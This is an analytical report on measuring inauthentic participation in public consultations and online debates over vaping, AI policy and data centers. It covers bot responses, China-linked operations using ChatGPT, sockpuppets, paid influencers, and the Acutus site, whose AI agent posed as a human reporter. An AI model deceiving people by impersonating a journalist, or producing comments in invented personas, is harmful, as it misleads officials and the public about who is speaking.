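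A minimum for the unauthorized share would have been much easier to establish than the share itself. If 400 randomly chosen senders had been contacted and 100 had replied, 60 denials would have put the minimum at 15%, with a sampling error of 3.5 percentage points. That is about 3,000 of the 20,000 emails, or at least 2,300 after allowing for sampling error. Learning this before the vote would have given the board good reason to postpone it, even without knowing whether the true share was 15% or 90%.

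The district could also have pursued some of the people who didn't reply. Suppose it picked 60 of the 300 silent senders at random, reached all of them by phone or post, and 30 denied sending the email. Combining the two groups gives

0.25 × 60% + 0.75 × 50% = 52.5%

with an interval of about 43% to 62%. Sixty determined follow-ups would be worth more than thousands of extra emails.

The sample has to be random, too. Staff had already examined the emails' wording and metadata, and if they first contacted the senders who looked most suspicious, the denial rate would overstate the problem. They would also need to ask people who had emailed in support of the rules the same question, to learn how many denials an honest campaign produces.

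### Ninety thousand answers about vapes

In 2023, British officials instead relied on technical traces to identify automated responses. The Department of Health and Social Care consulted for eight weeks on creating a "smokefree generation" and on youth vaping, including whether to restrict disposable vapes. It received 118,756 responses and discarded 90,835 of them (76%) as the work of bots, according to the UK government's *Creating a smokefree generation and tackling youth vaping consultation* (2024).

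The department gave three reasons. The data did not fit the path a person filling in the form by hand would have followed. Many responses were duplicates. They also arrived at high frequency from a small number of IP addresses, the numbers that identify internet connections.

In October 2026 Nason Maani and Anna Gilmore published a study of the episode in *Tobacco Control*. According to the University of Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026), no earlier peer-reviewed study had documented bots interfering on a large scale with an official consultation on public health. The totals had been public since early 2024, but Maani and Gilmore used a freedom of information request to find out what the discarded responses contained.

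The responses were crude. The consultation had 71 questions, according to *The UK Tobacco and Vapes Bill (2023/4)*, an earlier paper on the tobacco industry's arguments. All but two of the 90,835 responses answered exactly three, and none included written text. More than 99.9% opposed restrictions on disposable vapes, and the same number said they had heard about the consultation on social media. These details about the responses come from Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026), which summarizes the study at length.

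Removing the responses that the department rejected reversed the result. With every response included, 81.3% of respondents would have appeared to oppose the restrictions. Among the 27,921 responses that the department accepted, 79.6% supported them. The ban on disposable vapes went ahead.

Maani and Gilmore could not check how the department classified responses, because it refused to release the metadata. But the reversal would hold even if the classification had some errors. If nearly all the accepted respondents answered the question, about 22,200 supported restrictions and 5,700 did not. Opponents would have been in the majority only if more than 16,500 of the discarded responses, or 18%, came from real people. The department would then have discarded about three-quarters of all the real opponents. An error that large would invalidate most bot counts made on social media.

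One possible innocent explanation is that a campaign website let people press a button on social media and then submitted three ready-made answers for each person from its own server. The responses would then have been duplicates from a few IP addresses, not followed the form's normal path, and all named social media. The department called its identification unambiguous and may have had evidence against this explanation, but outsiders would need the metadata to confirm the identification.

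Nobody has identified the sender. Maani and Gilmore thought the pattern suggested a coordinated campaign and noted the tobacco industry's history of mass submissions, but they said the evidence could not establish who was responsible or who paid. The study does not say what technology the senders used. The Guardian described them as "AI bots", but a program can tick three boxes without a language model.

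A department spokesperson said its controls had worked effectively in this case, but the bots they caught had skipped 68 questions. Maani told the Guardian that "what we can't catch, we don't know about". An operator could have used a language model to fill in the form's 27 free-text boxes differently each time, and spread the responses over many connections and several weeks. Any such responses would be among the 27,921 that the department accepted.

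### Consultations on AI

Some government consultations on AI policy have been large enough to attract automated comments but small enough for a modest number of them to matter. The White House received more than 10,000 comments in 2025 on its planned AI Action Plan. The UK government received more than 11,500 responses to its consultation on copyright and AI, which closed in February 2025. Published surveys asking respondents to either consultation to confirm their submissions are hard to find. The totals also do not distinguish people who wrote independently from those who sent a letter drafted by a campaign.

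The vape bots outnumbered the responses to the copyright consultation by nearly eight to one. Officials would have noticed that many automated responses, but they might have missed 1,000 fluent and varied ones, which would have made up almost 9% of the total.

To compare the two sides of an AI consultation, an agency would need good response rates from both. Suppose it contacts people on each side and half of them reply. On one side, 5% of those who reply deny authorizing the comments filed in their names, and on the other, 25% do. Since any number of the people who didn't reply could also have unauthorized comments, the unauthorized share could be anywhere from 2.5% to 52.5% on the first side and from 12.5% to 62.5% on the second. The ranges overlap so much that the first side could have the larger share.

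Emailing each sender a confirmation link when a response arrives would be a cheaper check. The FCC had such a system in 2017, but Pew found that only 3% of the net neutrality comments had definitely gone through it. A confirmation link would stop most impersonation, because the email goes to the real owner of the address. It would also exclude real people who never click the link, and it would do less against invented respondents, since an operator who controls 1,000 mailboxes can have software click every link.

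California State Senator Christopher Cabaldon introduced a bill in February 2026, SB 1159, that would make clear that an AI system is not a "member of the public" under the state's open meeting laws and would let agencies ignore AI-generated comments. Officials would still have to identify those comments, and available detectors can flag a letter that a resident wrote herself and asked a chatbot to tidy up. The bill would have been little help to the air district, which needed to know whether 20,000 named people had agreed to write.

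## Fake accounts among opponents of AI and data centers

In 2026 several American investors and politicians argued that opposition to AI was less genuine than it looked. They mostly meant opposition to data centers, the buildings full of computers that run AI models, and they mostly blamed China.

### The case for foreign influence

Kevin O'Leary, a Canadian investor and television personality, made the boldest version of the claim. His company was planning Stratos, a Utah data center roughly twice the size of Manhattan. After a local planning council approved it in early May, O'Leary noticed an "immediate spike in misinformation", according to Michigan Public's *The theory taking the rich by storm*. He said his team had examined IP addresses and found "two cells inside of Utah" working for the Chinese government. When asked in a video quoted by 404 Media whether he was suggesting that these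 groups had used Chinese Communist Party money for a digital campaign against his project, O'Leary said it was "an irrefutable fact".

The Bitcoin Policy Institute, a nonprofit that mainly advocates for the crypto industry, made a longer written case that month in *Foreign Influence in the Campaign against American AI* (2026). The institute grants that Americans have legitimate concerns about water, energy costs and the power grid, but argues that communities can weigh them properly only if they know who is paying for and shaping the campaigns. It describes Chinese state media warning Americans about data centers' electricity use while Beijing subsidizes up to half the energy costs of China's own data centers. It also points to American nonprofits funded by Neville Roy Singham, a US expatriate in Shanghai, and to foreign billionaires whose foundations support groups that want a moratorium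 on new data centers.

On June 4, leading Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee asked the FBI and White House advisers for a briefing. They cited "evidence that strongly suggests foreign influence campaigns" against American AI development, according to Gizmodo (2026). Their letter drew on the institute's report and on one from Power the Future, an energy advocacy group. Gizmodo quotes Power the Future's claim that billionaires' money was "creating the false appearance of grassroots resistance".

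The best argument for taking the claim seriously is that China-linked accounts have done something similar before. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) notes that in 2022 the Spamouflage network used fake accounts to attack the company Lynas over its planned rare earths plant in Texas. China has also faced "little downside" when researchers exposed its campaigns, according to Darren Linvill of Clemson University, who co-wrote the report on the Digital Yard Signs network and was quoted in News Times' *China-linked influence operations tap US divisions on AI* (2026).

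Most of the evidence in the institute's report and the House letter does not concern fake accounts. E&E News' *Republicans probe China's influence in data center opposition* describes a case based on funding, overlapping messages and perceived ideological alignment. State broadcasters publish under their own names, and a nonprofit with foreign donors can have thousands of real members. In June Senator Tom Cotton also cited the Singham nonprofits in a letter to the Justice Department, and in July Representative Gooden (2026) asked the department whether groups were properly disclosing foreign money. All the funding allegations could be true even if none of the opposition came from automated accounts.

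The institute offers some evidence of coordination. Two sister outlets in the Singham network published articles critical of US technology policy on the same day, and a moratorium bill reached the Senate 107 days after more than 230 groups signed a letter calling for one. But allied groups often coordinate their timing, and groups commonly lobby for a bill before it is introduced. Several groups named in the report denied any Chinese funding or involvement, according to Michigan Public.

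O'Leary's claim is even weaker. The "cells" he named were a political consultancy, Elevate Strategies, and a nonprofit, Alliance for a Better Utah. Both denied working for China. According to the nonprofit, O'Leary had claimed that millions of dollars were involved, but its tax documents show revenue of about $200,000 in 2024, in line with the previous decade. His reference to IP addresses is also puzzling, because people outside a social media platform normally can't see which addresses its users connect from. Even if he were right about the money, both organizations have real, named employees.

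### What OpenAI found

OpenAI published more direct evidence on June 10, when it announced that it had banned two groups of ChatGPT accounts. The users behind the first group, which OpenAI named "Data Center Bandwagon", wrote prompts in Simplified Chinese and used VPNs (services that disguise a user's location) to reach ChatGPT from China, where OpenAI does not offer access. They asked for English comments in the voices of Americans from various backgrounds. OpenAI concluded that they probably worked for a private Chinese technology company whose clients included provincial governments. The users also uploaded a report on their strategies for influencing public opinion and setting up accounts that platforms would not detect.

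They asked for comic strips on an unusually technical subject, capacity auctions, in which a grid operator pays power plants to be available at times of peak demand. They argued that data centers were driving up the auction price at ordinary households' expense. Likely inauthentic accounts posted the comic strips on X with links to genuine news stories and hashtags such as #capacityauction. They also used #datacentersuccess, although the campaign opposed data centers.

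Besides its work on data centers, the group asked ChatGPT for insults aimed at Li Ying, a Chinese dissident known as Teacher Li. ChatGPT refused some of these requests. OpenAI also found requests for code to automate logins and manage interactions on several platforms, which suggests that software ran at least part of the operation. A work report about Facebook described building believable everyday personas, keeping backup accounts and separating the accounts' activity to hide their coordination from the platform. The operators therefore knew how investigators detect such networks, though they may not have used these methods themselves.

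The second group, "Tech and Tariffs", produced short comments and cartoons criticizing US trade and technology policy. It specified that the cartoons should show Donald Trump but not Xi Jinping. One user described the group's accounts as a "water army", a Chinese term for accounts that flood a platform with comments. The group's vocabulary suggested ties to China's public security system, but OpenAI could not determine who it worked for.

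OpenAI separately identified a set of X accounts that, starting in late 2025, falsely claimed that someone had stolen their ChatGPT data. None appeared to have posted text from OpenAI's models, but they kept amplifying the "Tech and Tariffs" accounts. Once, accounts from both sets quoted the same unrelated post within a few hours. All the accounts that quoted it were new, with few or no followers, and X had apparently suspended them without OpenAI's help. OpenAI therefore judged from behavior, not from AI-written text, that the accounts claiming data theft probably belonged to the same network as the second group's accounts.

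OpenAI rated "Tech and Tariffs" as Category One on the Breakout Scale, which grades how far an influence campaign spreads. Category One means activity on a single platform with no sign that it spread further. OpenAI published no rating for "Data Center Bandwagon". It said that campaign's comments appeared on several platforms, but it found "no evidence of meaningful breakout". It did not state how many social media accounts either campaign used.

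### Two hundred accounts in a farm of 200,000

In late August, X announced that it had found a bot farm of about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts, including 200 (about 0.1%) whose posts on US policy toward AI and energy "could manipulate a legitimate debate". X added that it suspends accounts that violate its authenticity policy, according to Deseret News (2026).

X left out most of the information an outsider would need to judge the finding. The Next Web's *X said Chinese bots fuelled the data centre backlash. A researcher checked* notes that X named no accounts or operators, gave no figures for reach and did not explain its evidence of ties to China. X also did not describe what the other 199,800 accounts were doing. The 200 accounts could have been a dedicated campaign, or they could have been part of a large spam operation that covered many subjects.

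Linvill could check part of the announcement because Clemson has a tool that keeps data from suspended X accounts. He searched for #capacityauction, a hashtag he had noticed in X's screenshots, and found 90 posts, all from January 2026. He identified at least 59 accounts, none of which had received any engagement. Each had posted two or three times before X suspended it. X had therefore suspended at least some of the accounts months before its August announcement.

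Some of the posts in X's screenshots had also appeared in OpenAI's report, and Linvill called the two findings "very, very clearly connected". Adding them together would count the same campaign twice.

"No real humans saw these posts about data centers," Linvill said. That goes slightly beyond his evidence, because people can see a post without liking it or replying, as happened with the Digital Yard Signs network. But the accounts in that network replied to popular posts, whereas the data center accounts had almost no time to attract readers. The hashtag search could also have missed accounts that used other tags or none. If all 59 accounts belonged to the group X described, about 140 of that group are unaccounted for.

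X's announcement reached many more people than the campaign it described, with 3.2 million views when The Next Web reported on it. Some coverage made the campaign sound more successful than X had. Axios titled its article *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026), but the text describes an attempt rather than an effect. OECD's *Chinese AI-Driven Bot Farm Manipulates US AI Policy Debate on X* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident monitor, states that the accounts spread misinformation, though X had not called any of their claims false.

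Renée DiResta complained in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again* that unnamed politicians were already talking about "200,000 Chinese accounts manufacturing opposition to American data centers". That figure is 1,000 times the relevant number, and the claim assumes that the posts persuaded people.

Others drew broad conclusions without changing the number. Representative Jared Moskowitz, a Florida Democrat, responded by accusing China and other adversaries of "multiple psyop operations", according to Washington Free Beacon's *Chinese Fake Accounts Push Anti-Data Center Drive*. Alabama Daily News (2026) reported the finding alongside Senator Tommy Tuberville's view that Chinese propaganda was partly behind the opposition in Alabama, where he is running for governor.

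Texas governor Greg Abbott, who had just moved to freeze data center construction, rejected that explanation for his decision. He agreed that China was trying to influence the debate but said he had acted after listening to constituents. His denial is weak evidence by itself, since a politician is unlikely to admit being fooled by bots. However, the accounts Linvill found had no visible audience, which makes Abbott's denial more believable.

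### Spamouflage and pages that post for money

The monitoring company Graphika has looked for fake accounts in the data center debate on several platforms, including Facebook, Bluesky and TikTok. Its analyst Dina Sadek, co-author of *Cheap Tricks*, said in WIRED's *China Didn't Make People Hate Data Centers* that domestic US actors were leading the online opposition. As of June, Graphika had found no organized or large-scale foreign campaign, with two exceptions, one of which was a network of accounts with AI-generated avatars that commented on many social issues and mentioned US tech companies only "sporadically".

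A later count was also small. Graphika linked 119 inauthentic accounts on ten platforms to Spamouflage, according to Radio Big Boy's *China-Linked Bot Farm Spread Anti-Data Center Content, X And OpenAI Find*. The accounts posted AI-generated text and images about AI, data centers and US-China competition, so fewer than 119 may have opposed data centers.

In October, Graphika's *The #Americans* (2026) described three sets of Spamouflage-linked activity on X ahead of the midterm elections. Posts in all three contained full-width punctuation, which suggests that someone was typing English on a Chinese-language keyboard. Most of the engagement came from inside the networks. Linvill told the Associated Press that Spamouflage was "famously bad at mimicking real Americans" (Tang, 2026, *Graphika finds China-linked Spamouflage accounts posing as US voters on X*).

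But one of the accounts had been a Philippine culture page with more than 200,000 followers before its operators bought, hijacked or otherwise acquired it. An audience that size would give a campaign against data centers the reach that the January accounts lacked. The account had posted both for and against Trump, so a researcher would have trouble assigning it to one side of a debate.

Sadek's second exception was Facebook pages with AI-generated images attacking data centers. Many had administrators in Bangladesh, and she thought the pages might exist only to make money. 404 Media found hundreds of such pages, with names like "Life in Texas" and "History of Wisconsin". A typical image shows a message against data centers mowed into a field, with a caption crediting a local farmer. Almost identical images appear on pages for other states.

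These pages attracted far more engagement than the accounts Linvill found. Many of the images had thousands of likes and hundreds of shares. Some commenters supported the message, while others were angry that the images were made with AI or pointed out that the same farmer seemed to appear in every state.

How much the pages inflate the opposition depends on whether one counts pages or likes. The pages' operators may have no opinion on data centers, so counting each page as a local opponent would add people who do not exist. The likes may come from real residents who dislike data centers and thought the picture showed a real protest. An official of Local Progress, a nonprofit that works with local politicians, argued that content farms had started posting about data centers because opposition was already so common. That is plausible for pages that earn money from attention, although Facebook's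 recommendations can also make a subject look more popular than it is.

### Why none of these counts gives a share

To turn X's 200 accounts into a share, a researcher would need to know how many accounts opposed data centers on X over the same period, which X did not publish. The researcher would also need to know what fraction of the fake accounts X had caught. In the NATO experiment with purchased engagement, X removed 82% of the fake accounts within five weeks, but it may catch a much smaller share of accounts run by a careful operator.

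The table shows the share for several possible totals, assuming that all 200 accounts were fake and opposed data centers. The total would be 244 if X caught 82% of such accounts and 4,000 if it caught 5%.

| Accounts opposing data centers on X | Fake share if X caught 82% | Fake share if X caught 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4.9% | 80% |
| 50,000 | 0.5% | 8% |
| 500,000 | 0.05% | 0.8% |

X's announcement supports only a minimum of about 200 fake accounts, if X identified them correctly. It cannot rule out any figure in the table, though the lowest total is hard to believe for a national controversy and nobody has shown that X misses 95% of these accounts.

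The share of posts that are fake depends as much on the topic chosen as on the total number of fake posts. Among posts tagged #capacityauction in January, the fake share could have been close to 100%, because few ordinary people would use such an obscure tag. In the whole data center debate on X that month, 90 posts would have been a tiny share. By August, X had suspended the accounts, so they contributed nothing.

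Graphika's 119 accounts and the hundreds of Facebook pages have the same problem. Adding them to X's 200 wouldn't give a meaningful total, because some of the Spamouflage accounts may also be in X's bot farm and a Facebook page is a different unit from an X account. None of the counts covers supporters of data centers, so they can't show which side had more fake accounts.

### Interested companies with the only access

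OpenAI needs data centers, and so do the AI businesses of Elon Musk, who owns X. The Next Web's *OpenAI says China-linked accounts used ChatGPT to fuel opposition* (2026) called the timing of OpenAI's report convenient. Samuel Woolley, who studies propaganda at the University of Pittsburgh, said every report he had seen on Chinese propaganda about data centers came from a big technology company with a "vested interest" in building them.

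Yet some of this evidence could only have come from companies with a stake in the debate. Only OpenAI could read the operators' prompts and the work reports they uploaded. X can see login patterns, devices and IP addresses. Researchers who rejected evidence from such companies would have to rely on what accounts post in public, and careful operators can disguise much of that.

The companies are most credible when they say things that go against their own interests. OpenAI could have helped its case by claiming that Chinese posts had turned Americans against data centers, but it reported that the posts got little engagement. "The debate existed already," said Ben Nimmo, who leads OpenAI's investigations. X called the debate legitimate.

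Their claims about who was behind the accounts need more support. DiResta, who used to analyze accounts removed by platforms at the Stanford Internet Observatory, points out that technical signals may show that a network operates from China but not who runs it or whether the government directs it. OpenAI described the prompts and work reports behind "Data Center Bandwagon" but did not explain how it linked the operators to a government contractor. X gave even less information about its 200,000 accounts. Linvill's search confirms that the posts existed and that X suspended the accounts, but it is impossible to tell who ordered the posts from their hashtags and cartoons.

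Even proof of a government contract would not mean that data centers are a priority for Beijing. Linvill said most Chinese operations try to silence members of the diaspora or target neighbors such as Taiwan, Japan and the Philippines. He could not rule out secret payments to influencers, but thought China had no need for them because so many real people already opposed data centers.

The companies also decide which networks to look for and which to announce. If OpenAI and X looked harder for fake opponents of data centers than for fake supporters, they could give the public a lopsided picture even if they were right about every account they named. Platforms once reduced this problem by giving outside researchers data on the accounts they removed. DiResta, who has a professional interest in that work, wants them to do so again. Linvill's check shows how useful even a small amount of such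 data can be.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation post

The sharpest questions about artificial reach concerned a post about AI risk in general. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that the company and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives" in a race toward superintelligence. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the post passed 100 million views within days. A similar post by Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in 2024, drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma's resignation from Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million in its first 48 hours.

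Account-level evidence that Coxon's post was spread artificially, such as a list of fake accounts that reposted it, is hard to find, and Lichtenberg does not allege any. Readers might still suspect that somebody bought the views, because the post got sixteen times as many as Leike's. At the 2022 price of ten euros for 90,000 fake views, 100 million would cost about €11,000, so money would not have been an obstacle.

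Lichtenberg offers other explanations. By September, data centers had made AI a heated political issue, which it had not been when Leike resigned. Senior Anthropic researchers publicly backed Coxon, and Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell". Lichtenberg also describes cascades, in which people take a claim more seriously because they keep seeing it, and says an accident of timing or of X's algorithm can start one. A cascade can make agreement look wider than it is even when no bots are involved.

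Lichtenberg treats the views as a measure of agreement when he writes that "over 100 million accounts on X" showed the public was ready to hear such warnings. But one account can generate several views, and some viewers thought Coxon was wrong. Even if every view were genuine, the total would not measure how many people agreed with him.

Outsiders could use the number of reposts as a rough first check for fake views. Sharma's post had a million views and about 5,000 reposts, or one repost for every 200 views. At that rate, Coxon's post would have had about 500,000 reposts. A far lower number would be a reason to ask X for its records, but it would not prove that views were fake, because people who do not follow an author may be less likely to repost.

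## Fake and paid accounts on the side of the AI industry

Critics of the AI companies likewise accuse the industry of paying to create a false appearance of public support for light regulation. Most of their evidence concerns Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums), and its nonprofit offshoot, Build American AI. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave the super PAC $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million. Build American AI does not have to name its donors. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* reports that the nonprofit planned an eight-figure advertising campaign for federal AI rules in place of state ones.

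According to Transformer's *How to buy an AI 'grassroots' movement*, Build American AI spent $500,000 to $600,000 on ads that collected most of the names on its list of more than 500,000 "grassroots" supporters. That is about a dollar per name, roughly four times the average price of verifying a fake American account. Many of the people on the list appear to be real, but it is less clear what they support. One ad said that "Congress must act now", so someone who wanted strict regulation could have signed up and been counted as a supporter, an error that removing bots from the list would not correct.

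Brad Carson, who co-leads the rival group Public First Action, called the list "vaporware". His group presents itself as fighting "Big Tech", although its only disclosed donor is Anthropic.

### Accounts under false names

The case that most clearly involves bots is the least documented. Obsolete, a publication critical of the industry, mentions that Tyler Johnston found porn bots named Melanie boosting posts by groups tied to Leading the Future. Johnston runs the Midas Project, which publishes investigations of AI companies under the name Model Republic. Obsolete does not give the number of bots or boosts, and Johnston's original figures are hard to find. Even a large number would not show that the groups had paid for the boosts, because spam bots may share political posts just to look active. It would help to check whether the same bots boosted unrelated posts as often.

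The evidence is much better for two accounts on X that Johnston and the journalist Taylor Lorenz linked to Build American AI. "Doomers are dumb" mocked people who worry about AI, and "John Doomer" pretended to be one of them. In June 2026 Build American AI admitted that one of its outside vendors was behind multiple anonymous sockpuppets that Johnston and Lorenz had exposed, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. The admission confirms the link but does not establish who, if anyone, at Build American AI knew what the vendor was posting, or whether the vendor used software to post.

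A researcher who sorted accounts by what they posted would have counted John Doomer as an opponent of AI, although a vendor working for an industry group ran the account. It called supporters of AI "organic drone[s]" and posted a picture of an assault rifle two weeks before an attack on OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. In Tilly's terms, the account added to the opponents' numbers but damaged their worthiness. Some of its posts, such as a boast about mailing dryer lint to tech companies to sabotage their data centers, were absurd enough to pass for parody, and readers who took them as jokes would not have thought worse of real opponents.

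The accounts probably had little reach. The Tech Oversight Project's *Leading the Future Funding False-Flag Calls for Violence, Zombie Preemption Reemerges* says that people affiliated with the super PAC, including its co-leader Josh Vlasto, did almost all of the amplifying. The group campaigns against the big technology companies, but this claim makes the accounts look less influential.

### A news site without reporters

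In early 2026, a "Michael Chen" from the news site Acutus emailed Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, with loaded questions about an AI bill in Tennessee. Calvin forwarded the email to Johnston, who concluded in the April article *The reporters at this news site are AI bots* that Chen was an AI agent.

Johnston reached that conclusion after running the email and all 94 of the site's articles through Pangram's detector. It classified 69% of the articles as fully AI-generated, another 28% as partly AI-generated, and three articles as human-written. PauseAI's *Investigation reveals AI is being used to smear safety advocates* reports that the group received an email from Chen in February.

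Pangram also flags human drafts that AI has polished, so its results alone do not rule out human reporters. The site's code is stronger evidence. It contained a button labeled "Generate Story Draft" and a field of questions for an "AI interviewer". Reviews typically ended 44 seconds after a user began resolving the problems that the automated reviewer had found in an article. The reviewer still rated 42 of the 94 articles as needing revision when they went online. Some of the people quoted were real, including Joseph Fuller, a Harvard professor, who wrote that he had been pleased to share his thoughts with a site run by "independent journalists".

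The evidence about who was behind the site is less direct. Johnston found only four posts on X that linked to Acutus. Patrick Hynes, president of the public relations firm Novus, had written one and reposted another, and Acutus had quoted him as a source. Novus lists the consulting firm Targeted Victory as a client, and Targeted Victory's chief executive co-founded Leading the Future. But only about 15% of the articles were about AI. Others favored drug makers, the crypto industry and Republican Senate candidates, which would fit a public relations firm running the site for many clients. Landymore called the links to OpenAI "circumstantial" in *AI Agents Linked to OpenAI Are Pretending to Be Human Journalists*.

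Leading the Future partly confirmed the connection, saying that a third-party vendor had apparently used the platform without its knowledge and that it had stopped working with the vendor. Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* (2026) says the super PAC and OpenAI might be telling the truth when they distance themselves from the site, since layers of contractors are meant to separate such organizations from this kind of work.

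It is disputed whether OpenAI itself has funded Build American AI. The group's executive director, Nathan Leamer, told Transformer in a text message that OpenAI was one of four entities funding his project. OpenAI denies donating to the group, and Leading the Future says it has never received money from the company. Leamer may have been referring loosely to Brockman's personal donation, though he also wrote of "corporate funders" who "all have a say".

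Acutus had only four links on X, so it can hardly have affected a count of public support. It could have had more influence by reaching politicians, who rate traditional news well above social media as a guide to public opinion. The site offered its articles free to other publishers.

### Influencers paid to talk about China

Lorenz learned of another campaign when a marketing agency invited her to join it. She reported in WIRED in May 2026 that agencies were offering influencers deals such as $5,000 per TikTok video to spread Build American AI's message that China's progress in AI is a threat. Excerpts in The Tech Oversight Project's *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network Pushed Deceptive, Unethical Influencer Ad* (2026) describe a briefing document and sample lines, one of which ended "I'm Team USA!!!" Several other creators confirmed the details to Lorenz. IBTimes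 UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat* relies on her reporting, so it is not independent confirmation.

Two of the influencers posted on Instagram about the importance of American AI, one of them to 412,000 followers. Both labeled the posts as advertisements but did not name the sponsor, so their followers could not tell that the money came from a group lobbying over AI regulation. OpenAI told WIRED that it had no corporate affiliation with Build American AI or Leading the Future and had not funded them.

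At 2022 prices, $5,000 would have bought roughly 40 million fake views. Build American AI was evidently paying for something other than a large number of views, most likely the trust that followers place in someone they know.

### Similar posts and tracked links

In January 2026, more than a dozen conservative influencers, including Laura Loomer and Brad Parscale, posted against the AI OVERWATCH Act, a bill to keep advanced AI chips out of China. *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill* (Johnston, 2026) argued that suspicious similarities between the posts pointed to a coordinated but slapdash campaign.

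Similar wording is good evidence that the influencers had a common source, but weaker evidence that anyone paid them. They could have copied each other, or an opponent of the bill could have sent them all the same talking points without paying them. Posts that repeated the same unusual mistake would strengthen the case for a shared script. Proving payment would require evidence such as a contract, an invoice or an influencer's admission. Earlier posts by the same people making the same argument in their own words would be evidence against payment.

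In *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, published by Model Republic in November, Philip Dowdell found more than 80 influencers on X who had probably taken money to promote articles about AI. The clue was that they posted shortened links that briefly sent readers through an address at mycreator.studio before the article opened. The address carried a code for the influencer and the campaign, so somebody could count the clicks each influencer had produced.

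Dowdell traced the detour to Urban Legend, an influencer marketing company that pays per click or other action. Many of the links led to pages with "urban_legend" in the web address as the source of the visit. An older domain that WIRED had linked to the company in 2022 had also sent readers through mycreator.studio. Dowdell found over 8,000 posts with such links. Most of the posts had nothing to do with AI, but at least two dozen campaigns did.

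The timing of one link added to the suspicion. Upward News, a site that sells articles as advertising, published an unsigned piece praising the sale of Nvidia chips to China, and Urban Legend's first link to it appeared within two and a half hours. An enthusiast would have had no reason to send readers through Urban Legend's tracking address, although one could have found the article that quickly.

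The links are better evidence of the middleman's identity than of the client's. One post was labeled as an ad and named Build American AI, but most did not mention a sponsor. Several campaigns served Nvidia's interests, but that does not prove Nvidia paid for them. An influencer might have earned nothing if no followers clicked, and an unpaid user could have copied someone else's link. Repeated creator codes would help reveal such copying. Urban Legend declined to comment.

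Other reporting supports part of the case. One influencer who had shared over a hundred of the links invited her followers to sign up with Urban Legend as paid influencers. HuffPost had earlier reported on paid political posts connected to the company, which declined to discuss specific campaigns. The evidence for the AI campaigns still comes mainly from Model Republic. *Paid influencers pushed Nvidia's China chip sales while attacking AI critics* (Radauskas, 2026) covers the same investigation. But Model Republic has published its data, so other researchers can check the links.

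The industry's side is also hard to define in these campaigns. Build American AI paid people to describe China as a threat, while some of Urban Legend's influencers defended selling China chips. Others attacked OpenAI and Anthropic as "woke". A researcher could sort the accounts by their position on a particular bill, but not by whether they were for or against "the AI industry".

### What the detection methods would catch

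A bot detector would miss most of this activity because real people did most of the posting. A search for coordination would catch somewhat more of it.

| Case | Type | Would a bot detector flag it? | Would a coordination search find it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Melanie" accounts | Automated, by Johnston's account | Possibly | Possibly, if they boosted the same posts |
| The two "doomer" accounts | Inauthentic | Only if software ran them | Probably not, since they posted opposing messages |
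| Acutus | Automated writing on an inauthentic news site | No, it is not a social media account | No |
| Build American AI's videos | Paid human | No | Only if it compared what people said in them |
| Posts against the chip bill | Human, payment unproven | No | Probably |
| Urban Legend's links | Paid human, probably | No | Sometimes, if it followed the links to the articles |

Even shared links can be hard to notice among an influencer's ordinary posts. Suppose two influencers have each shared 200 different links, and five of them lead to the same sponsored articles. Their unweighted cosine similarity is

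5 / √(200 × 200) = 0.025

out of a maximum of 1. Giving rare links more weight would raise the score, by an amount that depends on how common their other links are. Dowdell avoided the problem by searching for the tracking address itself, but that works only for a company whose address somebody has already identified.

Paid influencers can dominate a debate without adding to its automated share. Suppose 10,000 people each post once against a chip bill. Eighty are paid influencers whose posts get 50,000 views each, and the other posts get 200 each. The influencers make up 0.8% of the accounts but receive 67% of the views. The automated share of both accounts and views is zero.

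### Who has searched each side

Many of the investigators are advocates. Tom's Hardware's *News site linked to OpenAI super PAC sent bots posing as journalists* describes the Midas Project as an AI safety nonprofit, and both known recipients of Chen's emails work for groups that want more regulation. Johnston says an anonymous account targeted him with AI-generated tweets. The best-supported findings do not depend on trusting the advocates: Build American AI's admission about the sockpuppets, Leading the Future's statement that a vendor used Acutus, and the influencers' confirmation of the offers Lorenz described.

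Nobody appears to have published an estimate of the automated share on the industry's side. A comparable search by a platform is also hard to find, as the disclosures by X and OpenAI concerned opponents of data centers. The gap between X's 200 accounts and the handful of sockpuppets that Lorenz and Johnston exposed is not good evidence that opponents of AI have far more fakes, because X can search the records of every account on its platform, while Lorenz and Johnston had to rely on public clues.

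The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported on influencers who warn about AI and on the AI safety movement's wealthy donors. It quoted the former White House adviser David Sacks, who blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's negative view of AI. Only three of the articles in Urban Legend's AI campaigns took a cautious or pro-safety position, but Urban Legend is a right-wing firm, so groups that wanted to pay influencers to support regulation might well use a different agency, whose links nobody has traced.

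Who did the searching may also explain why the two sides seem to cheat in different ways. Platforms and AI companies can see logins and prompts, so they found fake accounts among the opponents of data centers. Journalists and watchdogs received offers and followed links, so they mostly found paid people on the industry's side. Login records would not reveal a secret payment to a real influencer, and journalists following tracking links would miss a bot farm that never used them.

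## Whether platform records and polls can check the estimate

A platform can see an account's logins and devices, and which other accounts share them, even when the posts are carefully written. Suppose 300 accounts that support an AI bill claim to belong to people in 40 states, but all log in from the same six phones. Outsiders would find no hint of this in the posts.

These records can mislead too. Students in one dormitory may share an internet address, and a press officer may run five official accounts from one laptop. An operator can hide their internet address with a VPN or buy a separate phone for each account. Platform reviewers will therefore make mistakes, but they have better evidence than anyone outside the platform.

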